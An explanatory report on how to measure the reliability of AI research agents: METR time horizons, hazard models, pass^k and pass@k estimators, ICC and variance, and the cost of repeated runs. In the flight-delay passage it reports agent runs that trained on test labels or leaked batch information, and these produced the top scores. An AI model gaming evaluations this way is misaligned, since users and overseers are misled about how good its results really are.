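Comparing each agent's 80% horizon with its 50% horizon gives a simple test of Ord's model. If the hazard is constant, as the model assumes, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |
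| Claude Mythos Preview | about 3 h | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 |

Ord used the first pair and considered it close enough to the prediction, given the noise. The second comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and refers to METR's older suite. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, Opus 4.5 should have succeeded 80% of the time on 93-minute tasks, which are more than three times as long as METR found. The third pair comes from METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and gives only an upper limit for the ratio because the 50% horizon was at the edge of what the suite could measure.

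A later version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of 50% horizons. Individual ratios are noisy, but they are all lower than a constant hazard predicts. Agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts from their 50% horizon, and they succeed more often on long ones.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. These curves allow the hazard to rise or fall with task length, and Hamilton found that a falling hazard fitted better. Ord concluded that an agent probably becomes less likely to fail per minute as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) disputes this conclusion, because a curve fitted to many different tasks can fall slowly even if the hazard within each task is constant.

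### Why the 99% horizon is still unknown

A user who wants to delegate research without checking it would want the 99% horizon. METR's curve seems to provide this, since it gives a horizon for any success rate once *h* and *b* are known. For Opus 4.5, *h* is 289 minutes and *p*(27) is 0.8, so *b* = ln(4)/ln(289/27), or about 0.585. The table compares the resulting horizons with those from the half-life model.

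| Success rate | Half-life model | Curve through both Opus 4.5 values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 95% | 21 min | 1.9 min |
| 99% | 4.2 min | 7 seconds |

There are good reasons not to take the last column literally. It would mean that an agent that completes half of five-hour tasks can't be trusted with any task that takes a person longer than seven seconds.

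The estimate of the 99% horizon is very sensitive to the 80% horizon. If the true 80% horizon were 54 minutes instead of 27, *b* would be 0.83 and the 99% horizon would be 67 seconds, ten times as long. An error of that size is plausible with so few tasks. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve, and a Weibull curve through the original two points puts the 99% horizon at 2.5 seconds.

Faulty tasks also distort horizons at high success rates. METR's original suite has 66 tasks that take people under a minute. If one of them had a wrong answer key, a perfect agent would score 98.5% on them, and its 99% horizon would appear to be shorter than the shortest task. A few bad tasks can determine a 99% horizon while hardly affecting a 50% horizon. METR acknowledges in its paper that it has too little data to measure horizons even at 95%.

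A direct measurement would need many more tasks of similar length. To be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is at least 99%, a tester would have to see it succeed on about 300 different tasks in a row. Running 10 tasks 30 times each wouldn't be enough, because the agent might happen to be good at those 10. If each task took a person eight hours, one human attempt at each would take 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the human attempts in METR's original study. Someone would also have to check every task for errors, and the mix of tasks would have to resemble the work the user wants done.

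### What breaks simple compounding

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that agents never recover from mistakes, but they often do. For example, when a program crashes, an agent can read the error message and fix the bug. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and the agent completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to this kind of adaptation. When METR's staff read failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, they noticed that the later model was much more likely to change its approach after a failure instead of repeating the same action.

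This helps only when the agent notices the mistake, and using the wrong column of a dataset may produce no error message. METR also found that agents struggled more in environments without clear feedback, and much research is done in such environments.

#### Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty

Two tasks that each take a person four hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. One may be routine programming, while the other may depend on an idea the agent never has. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Suppose also that the hazard is constant within each task.

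| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Single constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 h | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 h | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 h | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |
| 16 h | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0.6% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than a single constant hazard would predict from the one-hour result. This is because the agent has failed nearly all of the hard tasks by eight hours, and the remaining successes come from the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. A researcher who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Zhao proves that constant, falling and rising hazards within tasks can all produce exactly the same METR-style curve when *b* is below 1.

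METR's data contain signs of such differences in difficulty. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Differences in difficulty also make an 80% horizon ambiguous. It can mean the length at which a typical task succeeds 80% of the time or the length at which the average over all tasks is 80%. According to Jonas Moss, whose analysis Zhao also cites, the two definitions give horizons that differ by about a factor of ten.

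Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a four-hour task as to succeed once at an eight-hour task of the same kind, so pass^2 at four hours should equal the success rate at eight hours. In the example above, pass^2 at four hours is the average of 0.84² and 0.06², which is 36%, and the success rate at eight hours is also 36%. Pass^2 at four hours would be lower than the eight-hour success rate if the hazard fell during a task, and higher if it rose.

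Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the results were evidence against a falling hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the newer data, three of the five leading models that allowed this stricter comparison gave the same result. But when Zhao left out tasks whose lengths had been estimated rather than measured by timing people, the results were not evidence against a falling hazard for any of the ten leading models.

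This casts doubt on Ord's second conclusion but doesn't establish the opposite. The test assumes that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones, and METR's data can't confirm that. The results for the five models could mean that the hazard rises during a task, or that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. AI assistants also did much of the mathematical derivation in Zhao's preprint, though Zhao reports personally checking the proofs. A better experiment would cut the same task to several lengths and run each version many times.

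#### Errors can feed on themselves

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to measure whether a model can carry out a long plan, separately from whether it can devise one. They gave the model a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Every turn was equally difficult, and the model needed no outside knowledge.

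Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. If errors were independent, it would have stayed level. Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

One possible cause was the growing amount of text the model had to read. To test this, Sinha and colleagues made a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong and measured its accuracy at a later turn. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made, an effect they called self-conditioning. Making the models larger didn't remove it, but models trained to reason before answering were largely free of it. Reasoning models could also do far more work in a single turn. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

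These models are now a year or more old, and adding numbers is very different from doing research. Still, the experiment shows that errors can compound more severely than the simple calculation suggests. A research agent rereads its own notes, code and interim results throughout a project, so it keeps seeing its early errors. If someone can tell that a run has gone wrong, starting again in a clean workspace may therefore work better than asking the same agent to continue.

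In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model that fails after long work makes the same mistake each time. They gave models the same problem repeatedly and divided their error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which changes. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error.

If each result scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, agent A from the first section has no variance, because it always fails the same four tasks, so its incoherence is zero. Agent B from that section succeeds 60% of the time on every task. Its squared bias is 0.4², or 0.16, and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so its incoherence is 0.24 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 60%.

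Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, among others. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its failures became. The same was true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so question difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. Larger models were more coherent in some tests and less coherent in others.

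Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the total error falls. It still affects what a user can do about failures. Combining several attempts reduces variance, and Hägele and colleagues confirmed that it lowered incoherence. This works for a question with a short answer but is much harder for a week-long research project, where ten attempts may produce ten different codebases that can't be averaged.

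### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also state in the post's full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in its earlier suites, and more open-ended tasks related to AI research.

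Progress continued on tasks with a checkable answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The newer rate amounts to tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate.

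A working week is a rough figure, and it doesn't mean that a user can safely hand over tasks of that length. If it is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours under the half-life model, but below 4 hours using the ratio METR found for Opus 4.5. Both estimates are extrapolated from other AI models, and they differ so much that a 50% horizon alone is a poor guide to the 80% horizon.

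The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Designing useful tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so the first result matters more here than the second. It suggests that an agent might work for a week on a well-defined engineering problem and still fail at the much shorter task of choosing a worthwhile experiment. Developers can train models by trial and error on code and mathematics because a program can score each attempt, but no such program exists for research questions. The result is limited to the models METR tested and the judgment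 of its staff, and it does not show how long the weakness will last.

It is unclear how far time horizons measured on METR's tasks carry over to real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents' track records inside OpenAI and Google point to much shorter horizons.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

When Claude Mythos Preview reached the edge of METR's chart, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected to the chart's headline figure. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argued that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address it. He told commentators who worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph that this was true only at 50%, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room if the graph required 80% or 95% success. He added that nobody had data at 95% or 99%, so nobody could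 assume those curves would keep rising.

METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate. The curve is steepest at 50% and almost flat near 100%. A small error in the measured success rate therefore has little effect on the estimated horizon near 50%, but makes the estimate nearly useless near 100%. On the curve for Opus 4.5, requiring 51% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon by 7%, while requiring 99% instead of 98% shortens it by 70%, from 22 seconds to 7.

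METR also argues that choosing the 50% threshold has hardly affected the trend. In the later version of its paper, the 50% horizon doubles every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. If this pattern continues, agents will reach any given task length at 80% success some time after they reach it at 50%, so the 50% trend gives early warning. METR also publishes the 80% figures, so it hasn't hidden the gap.

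Marcus is right about the limits of the 50% horizon for users. It is a good measure of how capability changes over time, which is METR's main use for it. It is also useful to someone who can easily check results, although retrying a failed task may not help, because an agent's runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. It is of very little use for work that nobody will check. Marcus is also right that the task suite has room to measure longer 80% horizons, because it includes many tasks well over the horizon of about 3 hours.

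Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that even METR's 80% figures give readers too much confidence, because the tasks are unlike real work. A program scores them all, none involves other agents, few limit the resources an agent can use, and few heavily penalize a single mistake. METR itself lists these differences. An agent that succeeds on 80% of such tasks may do worse in a laboratory where one wrong command can destroy a dataset.

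How long users will wait for high reliability depends heavily on which curve is right. If every horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon if the hazard is constant, and about 41 months after it on the curve fitted to Opus 4.5. Both forecasts agree on the 50% horizon that METR measures, so only results at much higher success rates could show which is closer.

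## How is reliability calculated from repeated runs?

Testers estimate an agent's chance of success on a task by running the agent several times and calculating the share of runs that succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs of a replication task, and a user wants to know how often three runs would all succeed. The standard estimate is 29%, which is lower than the 34% obtained by calculating 0.7³.

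### Estimating pass^k and pass@k for one task

Let *n* be the number of runs and *c* the number that succeeded. The standard estimates come from imagining that the tester picks *k* of the *n* runs at random. There are C(*n*, *k*) = *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) ways to do this. In C(*c*, *k*) of them every chosen run is a success, and in C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of them every chosen run is a failure. This gives:

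pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to choose three of the 10 runs. Of these, 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 35/120, or 0.29, and the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 0.99. Using the success rate of 0.7 in the simple formulas, *p*^*k* and 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives 0.34 and 0.97.

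The plug-in formulas are biased because they treat the observed success rate as the true one. Suppose the true chance of success is 50%, so pass^2 is 25%, and a tester makes two runs. A quarter of the time both runs succeed and the plug-in estimate is 100%. Half the time one succeeds and the estimate is 25%, and a quarter of the time neither does and the estimate is zero. These estimates average 37.5%, which is too high. The standard estimate is 100% when both runs succeed and zero otherwise, so it averages 25%, the true value. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the plug-in formula amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so it can count the same successful run twice. For pass@k, the bias makes the estimate too low.

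| *k* | pass^k, standard | pass^k, plug-in | pass@k, standard | pass@k, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 49% | 93.3% | 91% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 34.3% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 16.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 5.8% | 100% | 99.99% |

The last row, again for 7 successes in 10 runs, shows a drawback of the standard estimate. That estimate is zero whenever *k* is larger than the number of successes. For 19 successes in 20 runs, the standard estimate of pass^20 is zero, while the plug-in estimate is 36%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks with 20 runs each, reports the plug-in version for this reason.

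The plug-in formula is a reasonable choice for describing a single task. The standard estimate is better for an average over many tasks because its errors on different tasks tend to cancel out, while the plug-in formula is biased in the same direction on every task. This bias can be large when *k* is close to *n*. With five runs per task and a true success rate of 50%, the plug-in estimate of pass^5 averages 11%, while the true value is 3%. Anyone comparing two published pass^k scores should check that both use the same estimator.

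### Averaging over tasks

A tester has to calculate pass^k and pass@k for each task before averaging, as with agent A. Pooling all the runs first can give badly wrong results.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repairs. One agent, which used DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for coding, succeeded in 34.4% of its runs overall. Its pass^5 was 15.5% and its pass@5 was 52.9%. Putting the overall rate into the simple formulas gives a pass^5 of 0.5% and a pass@5 of 88%. The agent was much more consistent than those estimates suggest, and retrying would help it much less.

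The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the share of tasks on which *k* runs would produce both successes and failures. For DeepSWE-preview and *k* = 5, that share was 37%. An agent using Devstral-2, a stronger model, had a success rate of 63.5% and would have had mixed results on 27% of tasks over five runs.

### Variance between and within tasks

An agent's scores vary because some tasks are harder than others and because the agent does better on some runs of a task than on others. The between-task variance measures how much the agent's average score differs from task to task. The within-task variance measures how much its scores on the same task differ from run to run, averaged over tasks.

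When every run either passes or fails, the between-task and within-task variances add up to *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the overall success rate. Agent A always solves the same six of ten tasks, and agent B has a 60% chance of solving each one. Both have a total variance of 0.24, but A's is all between tasks and B's is all within tasks.

Separating the variances shows what a tester gains from more runs. If an agent attempts *M* tasks *N* times each, the standard error of its average score is

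√((between-task variance + within-task variance / *N*) / *M*)

Extra runs per task shrink only the within-task part of the variance, while extra tasks shrink both the within-task and between-task parts. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks graded by programs that can give partial credit. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within tasks.

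| Design | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|
| 87 tasks, 1 run each | 4.6 points |
| 87 tasks, 5 runs each | 4.2 points |
| 87 tasks, unlimited runs | 4.1 points |
| 435 tasks, 1 run each | 2.1 points |

Repeated runs show how consistently an agent solves each task, which a single run cannot. Sonnet ran five times on each of 87 tasks, and solved 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. It passed 19.3% of all runs, so it solved the other 12 tasks about two times in five on average. A single run per task would typically have produced about 17 passes. About five of those would have come from the 12 tasks Sonnet solved inconsistently, but a single run could not have shown which five. For estimating only the average, the same 435 runs might have been better used on new tasks.

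The standard errors in the table measure uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks like these 87. For a user who cares only about these 87 tasks, differences between tasks add no uncertainty, and running each task five times instead of once cuts the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.0. Repeated runs also help more when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because a task that is hard for both lowers both scores, and this effect partly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

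Testers sometimes treat every run as a separate task, which makes results look far more precise than they are. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks of varying difficulty. The average score was 48%. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 tasks gave 2.5 points. Adding more runs on the same tasks shrank the incorrect standard error further.

Within-task variance is an average and may not describe any particular task. In the data from Sediqin and colleagues, the average variance of 0.040 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2. The median task had a standard deviation of 0.007, compared with 0.350 for the tasks on which Sonnet's result moved between pass, partial credit and fail. Most tasks were almost perfectly stable, but about a quarter were very unstable, and a user would want to know which ones those were.

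### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

For Sonnet, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.143/0.183, or 0.78. Agent A's ICC is 1 and agent B's is 0. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used the ICC to test whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues proposed reporting it alongside accuracy for AI agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025).

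For pass-or-fail tasks, two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − ICC), where *m* is the mean accuracy. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two evaluations with the same accuracy of 73% but ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs of the same task would disagree 13% of the time in the first evaluation and 28% in the second.

Researchers ran models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that requires reasoning, web search and other tools. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.30, while GPT-5 had an accuracy of 44.2% and an ICC of 0.63. The researchers concluded that GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent. They advise developers replacing one agent with another to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises.

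This rule is too strict, because the ICC depends on the tasks as well as the agent. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 95% but an ICC of zero, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks. A similar effect appeared on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. GPT-5 with web search was more accurate than GPT-4o with web search (77% against 64%) but had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). This was partly because GPT-5's runs disagreed somewhat more often (on about 18% of repeats against 13%), and partly because its between-task variance was about half of GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend publishing the within-task variance, which avoids this confusion.

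The ICC also tends to be too high when a tester makes only a few runs. Chance widens the gaps between the tasks' average scores, and the formula counts the extra variation as real differences between tasks. For GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. A tester can remove most of this error by subtracting the within-task variance, divided by the number of runs, from the variance of the task averages. For Sonnet, which had five runs per task, the correction would change the ICC by only about 0.01.

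### How uncertain are pass@k and pass^k?

An estimate of pass^k from ten runs can be far from the truth. Its standard error is hard to work out because the groups of runs behind it overlap. The 120 groups of three runs in the first example share the same ten runs, so they contain much less information than 120 separate trials. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact formula for the variance on one task:

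Variance of the pass^k estimate = Σ *w*ᵣ (*p*^(2*k* − *r*) − *p*^(2*k*)), summed over *r* = 1 to *k*

Here *w*ᵣ = C(*k*, *r*) C(*n* − *k*, *k* − *r*) / C(*n*, *k*), the probability that two randomly chosen groups of *k* runs share exactly *r* runs. Replacing *p* with 1 − *p* gives the variance of the pass@k estimate.

For ten runs and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is 22 percentage points for the pass^3 estimate and 5 points for the pass@3 estimate. The 29% estimate in the first example is therefore very rough, while the 99% estimate is fairly precise. For an agent that usually fails, the pass@3 estimate is the less precise of the two.

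Nobody knows *p*, so a tester has to put the observed rate into the formula. When all runs succeed or all fail, this gives a calculated error of zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. An agent with a 90% success rate passes ten runs out of ten about 35% of the time. Even after ten straight successes, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, which would make pass^5 only 22%. Sonnet may likewise be less than fully reliable on the 12 tasks it solved every time, since an agent with an 80% chance on a task would solve it five times in a row about a third of the time.

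Other recent manuscripts contain similar formulas for a single task. Milletarì and Kundu mainly add a way to combine this single-task uncertainty with the differences between tasks, using the same method as for average scores. For Sonnet's 87 tasks, pass^5 is 12/87, or 13.8%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Pass@5 is 24/87, or 27.6%, with a standard error of 4.8 points.

One study used repeated runs to test a model from the Qwen family on about 500 business tasks, before and after additional training. The training raised the success rate by between 4 and 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. The difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant and pass@20 was almost identical, but pass^k rose more noticeably. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do, without teaching it to do many new ones. Despite the higher averages,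 the success rate fell on 28 of 104 banking tasks, while it rose on 69.

All of these formulas assume that an agent's chance of success on a task stays the same and that its runs are independent. These assumptions are doubtful when the agent depends on websites or a model hosted by a provider. Buran and Čadek point out in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated results often vary more than these assumptions allow, especially for agents. On a mathematics test and a test of tool use, a statistical model that allows for the extra variation fitted the results much better.

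Sediqin and colleagues may have run into this problem. In their first runs, Sonnet's result varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of 87 tasks. When they repeated 50 of those tasks five times each with the same settings, it varied on 46%. They had chosen the 50 at random within groups, so they would typically have found about 13 unstable tasks, but they found 23. Chance may explain part of the gap, but something may also have changed between the two sets of runs. Testers who make all their runs in one afternoon can't detect this kind of variation, and their error bars will be too narrow.

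### Results on a scale

Many research results are a matter of degree. A program may run 5% or 20% faster, and a predictive model may be slightly or much more accurate. Scoring such results as pass or fail throws away information, so a tester should look at the whole range of scores.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* reports 312 runs, 52 for each pairing of an agent and a model, which is enough to calculate reliability properly. The agents were pi, OpenCode and Hermes, and each used two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Each run began with a working program that predicted whether a US flight would leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight facts such as the airline, route and departure time. The agent could change the program and test it up to 40 times on flights from 2006. The researchers then scored the finished program on a million other flights from that year,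 which the agent had never seen. The original program had an AUC of 0.7148.

The median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The scoring had a standard error of about 0.0005, and retraining the same program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of the spread came from differences in what the agents did, including any caused by changes at the companies hosting the models.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data. Five trained on the labelled flights that were meant only for testing, and five used information from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. The seven highest scores all came from these ten runs, so a user who picked the highest score would very likely have picked a run that broke the rules. Removing the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 and the median pairing's standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107, but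 hardly changed the gaps between the pairings' averages.

#### Good and bad luck

To see how bad an unlucky result might be, a user needs a low percentile, such as the score that 95% of runs exceed, rather than a standard deviation. The table gives the range of scores when a user makes one or more attempts, rejects any that break the rules, and keeps the one that did best on the test flights available to the agents.

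| Attempts | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7220 | 0.7412 | 0.7587 |
| 3 | 0.7355 | 0.7493 | 0.7641 |
| 5 | 0.7409 | 0.7526 | 0.7645 |
| 10 | 0.7460 | 0.7548 | 0.7663 |

Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.024 but the 95th by only 0.008, so extra attempts mainly protected the user against bad luck. This is because, if a share *F* of single runs score *x* or less, the best of *k* attempts scores *x* or less with probability *F*^*k*. The median for the best of ten attempts is therefore the 93rd percentile for one attempt. Extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one is best. Here she could, because scores on the test flights ranked the runs almost exactly as scores on the hidden flights did.

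Estimating low percentiles takes many runs. Five runs have only a 23% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%, while 52 runs have a 93% chance.

#### Beating a baseline

A user who already has a working method mostly wants to know how often the agent will improve on it. On the 2006 flights, every run that followed the rules beat the original program, though the weakest did so by only 0.0007. The researchers then tried the same programs on flights from 2007, together with programs from a later set of runs with a larger model. Of the 446 programs, 33 did worse than the original, so the chance of an improvement fell from 100% to 93%. The average gain shrank from 0.028 to 0.009. A user should therefore measure the chance of an improvement on data as close as possible to the data she will use the result on.

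Pass^k and pass@k can also be applied to graded results once there is a baseline, by counting a run as a success if it beats the baseline. If each run has a 93% chance of doing so, five runs will all succeed about 70% of the time.

The baseline can also be another agent or model. The larger model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.0091 higher on average than GLM-5.3 Flash and had about fifteen times the list price. The difference was far too large to be chance, but with one run of each, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time. Agents using the same model were even harder to tell apart. When two of them were compared on their averages over three runs, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of cases, and a dependable ranking would have taken dozens of runs of each. These figures all come from one task, and the spread could be much larger or smaller on another.

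### Choosing a statistic

| What the user wants to know | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| How often does one run succeed? | Success rate, with a standard error based on the number of tasks |
| If I can check results and retry, how often will I get a right one? | pass@k |
| How often will the agent succeed every time? | pass^k |
| Which tasks can I hand over? | Successes and runs for each task, with a range for the true rate |
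| How much do repeated runs of the same task differ? | Within-task variance, with the ICC beside it |
| How bad could a single result be? | 5th percentile of the scores |
| Will the agent improve on my current method? | Share of runs that beat it on new data |
| Which of two agents should I use for a single run? | How often one run of the first beats one run of the second |

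## Why is it hard to measure reliability on research tasks?

A user who wants to hand over research without checking it needs strong evidence that the agent rarely fails. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time passes *n* independent runs in a row with probability 0.95^*n*, which drops below 5% at 59 runs. A tester therefore needs 59 successes and no failures to claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time. To claim a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the tester needs 299. That many runs are easy to do when each takes a minute and a program scores it, but a research run can take days, cost thousands of dollars and produce a paper that an expert has to read.

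### How many runs a claim needs

To claim a success rate of *R* with 95% confidence, a tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(*R*) runs with no failures. This is roughly 3/(1 − *R*), so claiming 99.9% takes about ten times as many runs as claiming 99%. A longer test can allow a failure or two.

| Success rate to claim | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
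| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of permitted failures before she starts. If she plans 59 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93, she has given the agent two ways to pass, and her confidence is lower than 95%.

Good agents will also often fail a test that allows no failures. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would complete 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. It would pass the 93-run test, which allows one failure, 76% of the time.

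The results of running an agent 59 times on one replication task apply only to that task. Estimating the agent's average performance on tasks of that kind requires running it on different tasks, such as 59 tasks once each.

### Telling two agents apart

Developers often want to know only whether a new version of an agent beats the old one, but even that can take many runs to find out. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six pairings of a model and a scaffold in 60,000 software-repair runs, using two settings for how random the model's output is. Each of the 12 resulting configurations went through the same 500 repairs ten times and got a score each time. The gap between a configuration's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

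The median configuration's score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so two scores from the same agent would differ by two points or more about a third of the time. If a paper reports a rise from 31% to 33% with one run per task, the rise may be due to chance alone.

The number of runs of every task that each agent needs is

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *Δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the agent's score and *Δ* is the gain the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size. If *σ* is 1.5 points, each agent must run every task about 9 times to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 times to detect a 1-point gain. Comparing two agents on 500 tasks then takes about 9,000 runs for the 2-point gain or 36,000 for the 1-point gain.

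Research benchmarks usually have far fewer tasks. PaperBench, for example, has 20 papers. If results on each task varied as much as they did in the software repairs, the average score over 20 tasks would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, because random variation averages out less over fewer tasks. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take about 220 runs of every task, or 4,400 runs per agent. That is almost as many as the 4,500 needed with 500 tasks, so a smaller benchmark barely reduces the total number of runs.

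### What 59 research runs would cost

Public figures for the price of a single research run are rare, but OpenAI's internal usage gives an idea of the scale. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The figure was about $23,000 for the heaviest-using tenth of staff. These sums cover several agents working on many tasks.

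Suppose one research run takes three days and costs $2,400 in model fees, and an expert paid $150 an hour needs four hours to judge the result. Each run then costs $3,000, and 59 runs cost $177,000. The runs would take 177 days one after another, or three days in parallel on enough machines, but grading them would still take 236 hours, or about six working weeks. A test with 299 runs would cost almost $900,000 and take 30 weeks to grade. These totals exclude the cost of the experiments' own computing, and each test would support a claim about only one task.

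Automatic checking makes it much easier to run a task many times. At the limit of $300 per attempt in Epoch AI's Erdős test, 59 attempts at one conjecture would cost at most $17,700. Shadow evaluations, in which scientists judge an agent's attempt at a question from their own unpublished research, are especially hard to repeat because every run takes up the time of the few people who know the work.

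### Where the variation comes from

A tester who knew why an agent's runs differ could remove the causes that don't matter to users and focus on those that do. The most obvious cause is sampling, the partly random choice of each token (a word or piece of a word). A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero didn't make their agents repeatable. For Devstral-2 in one scaffold, the standard deviation of the score rose from 1.1 to 1.6 points. This is partly because computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the other requests the hardware is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one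 the model picks.

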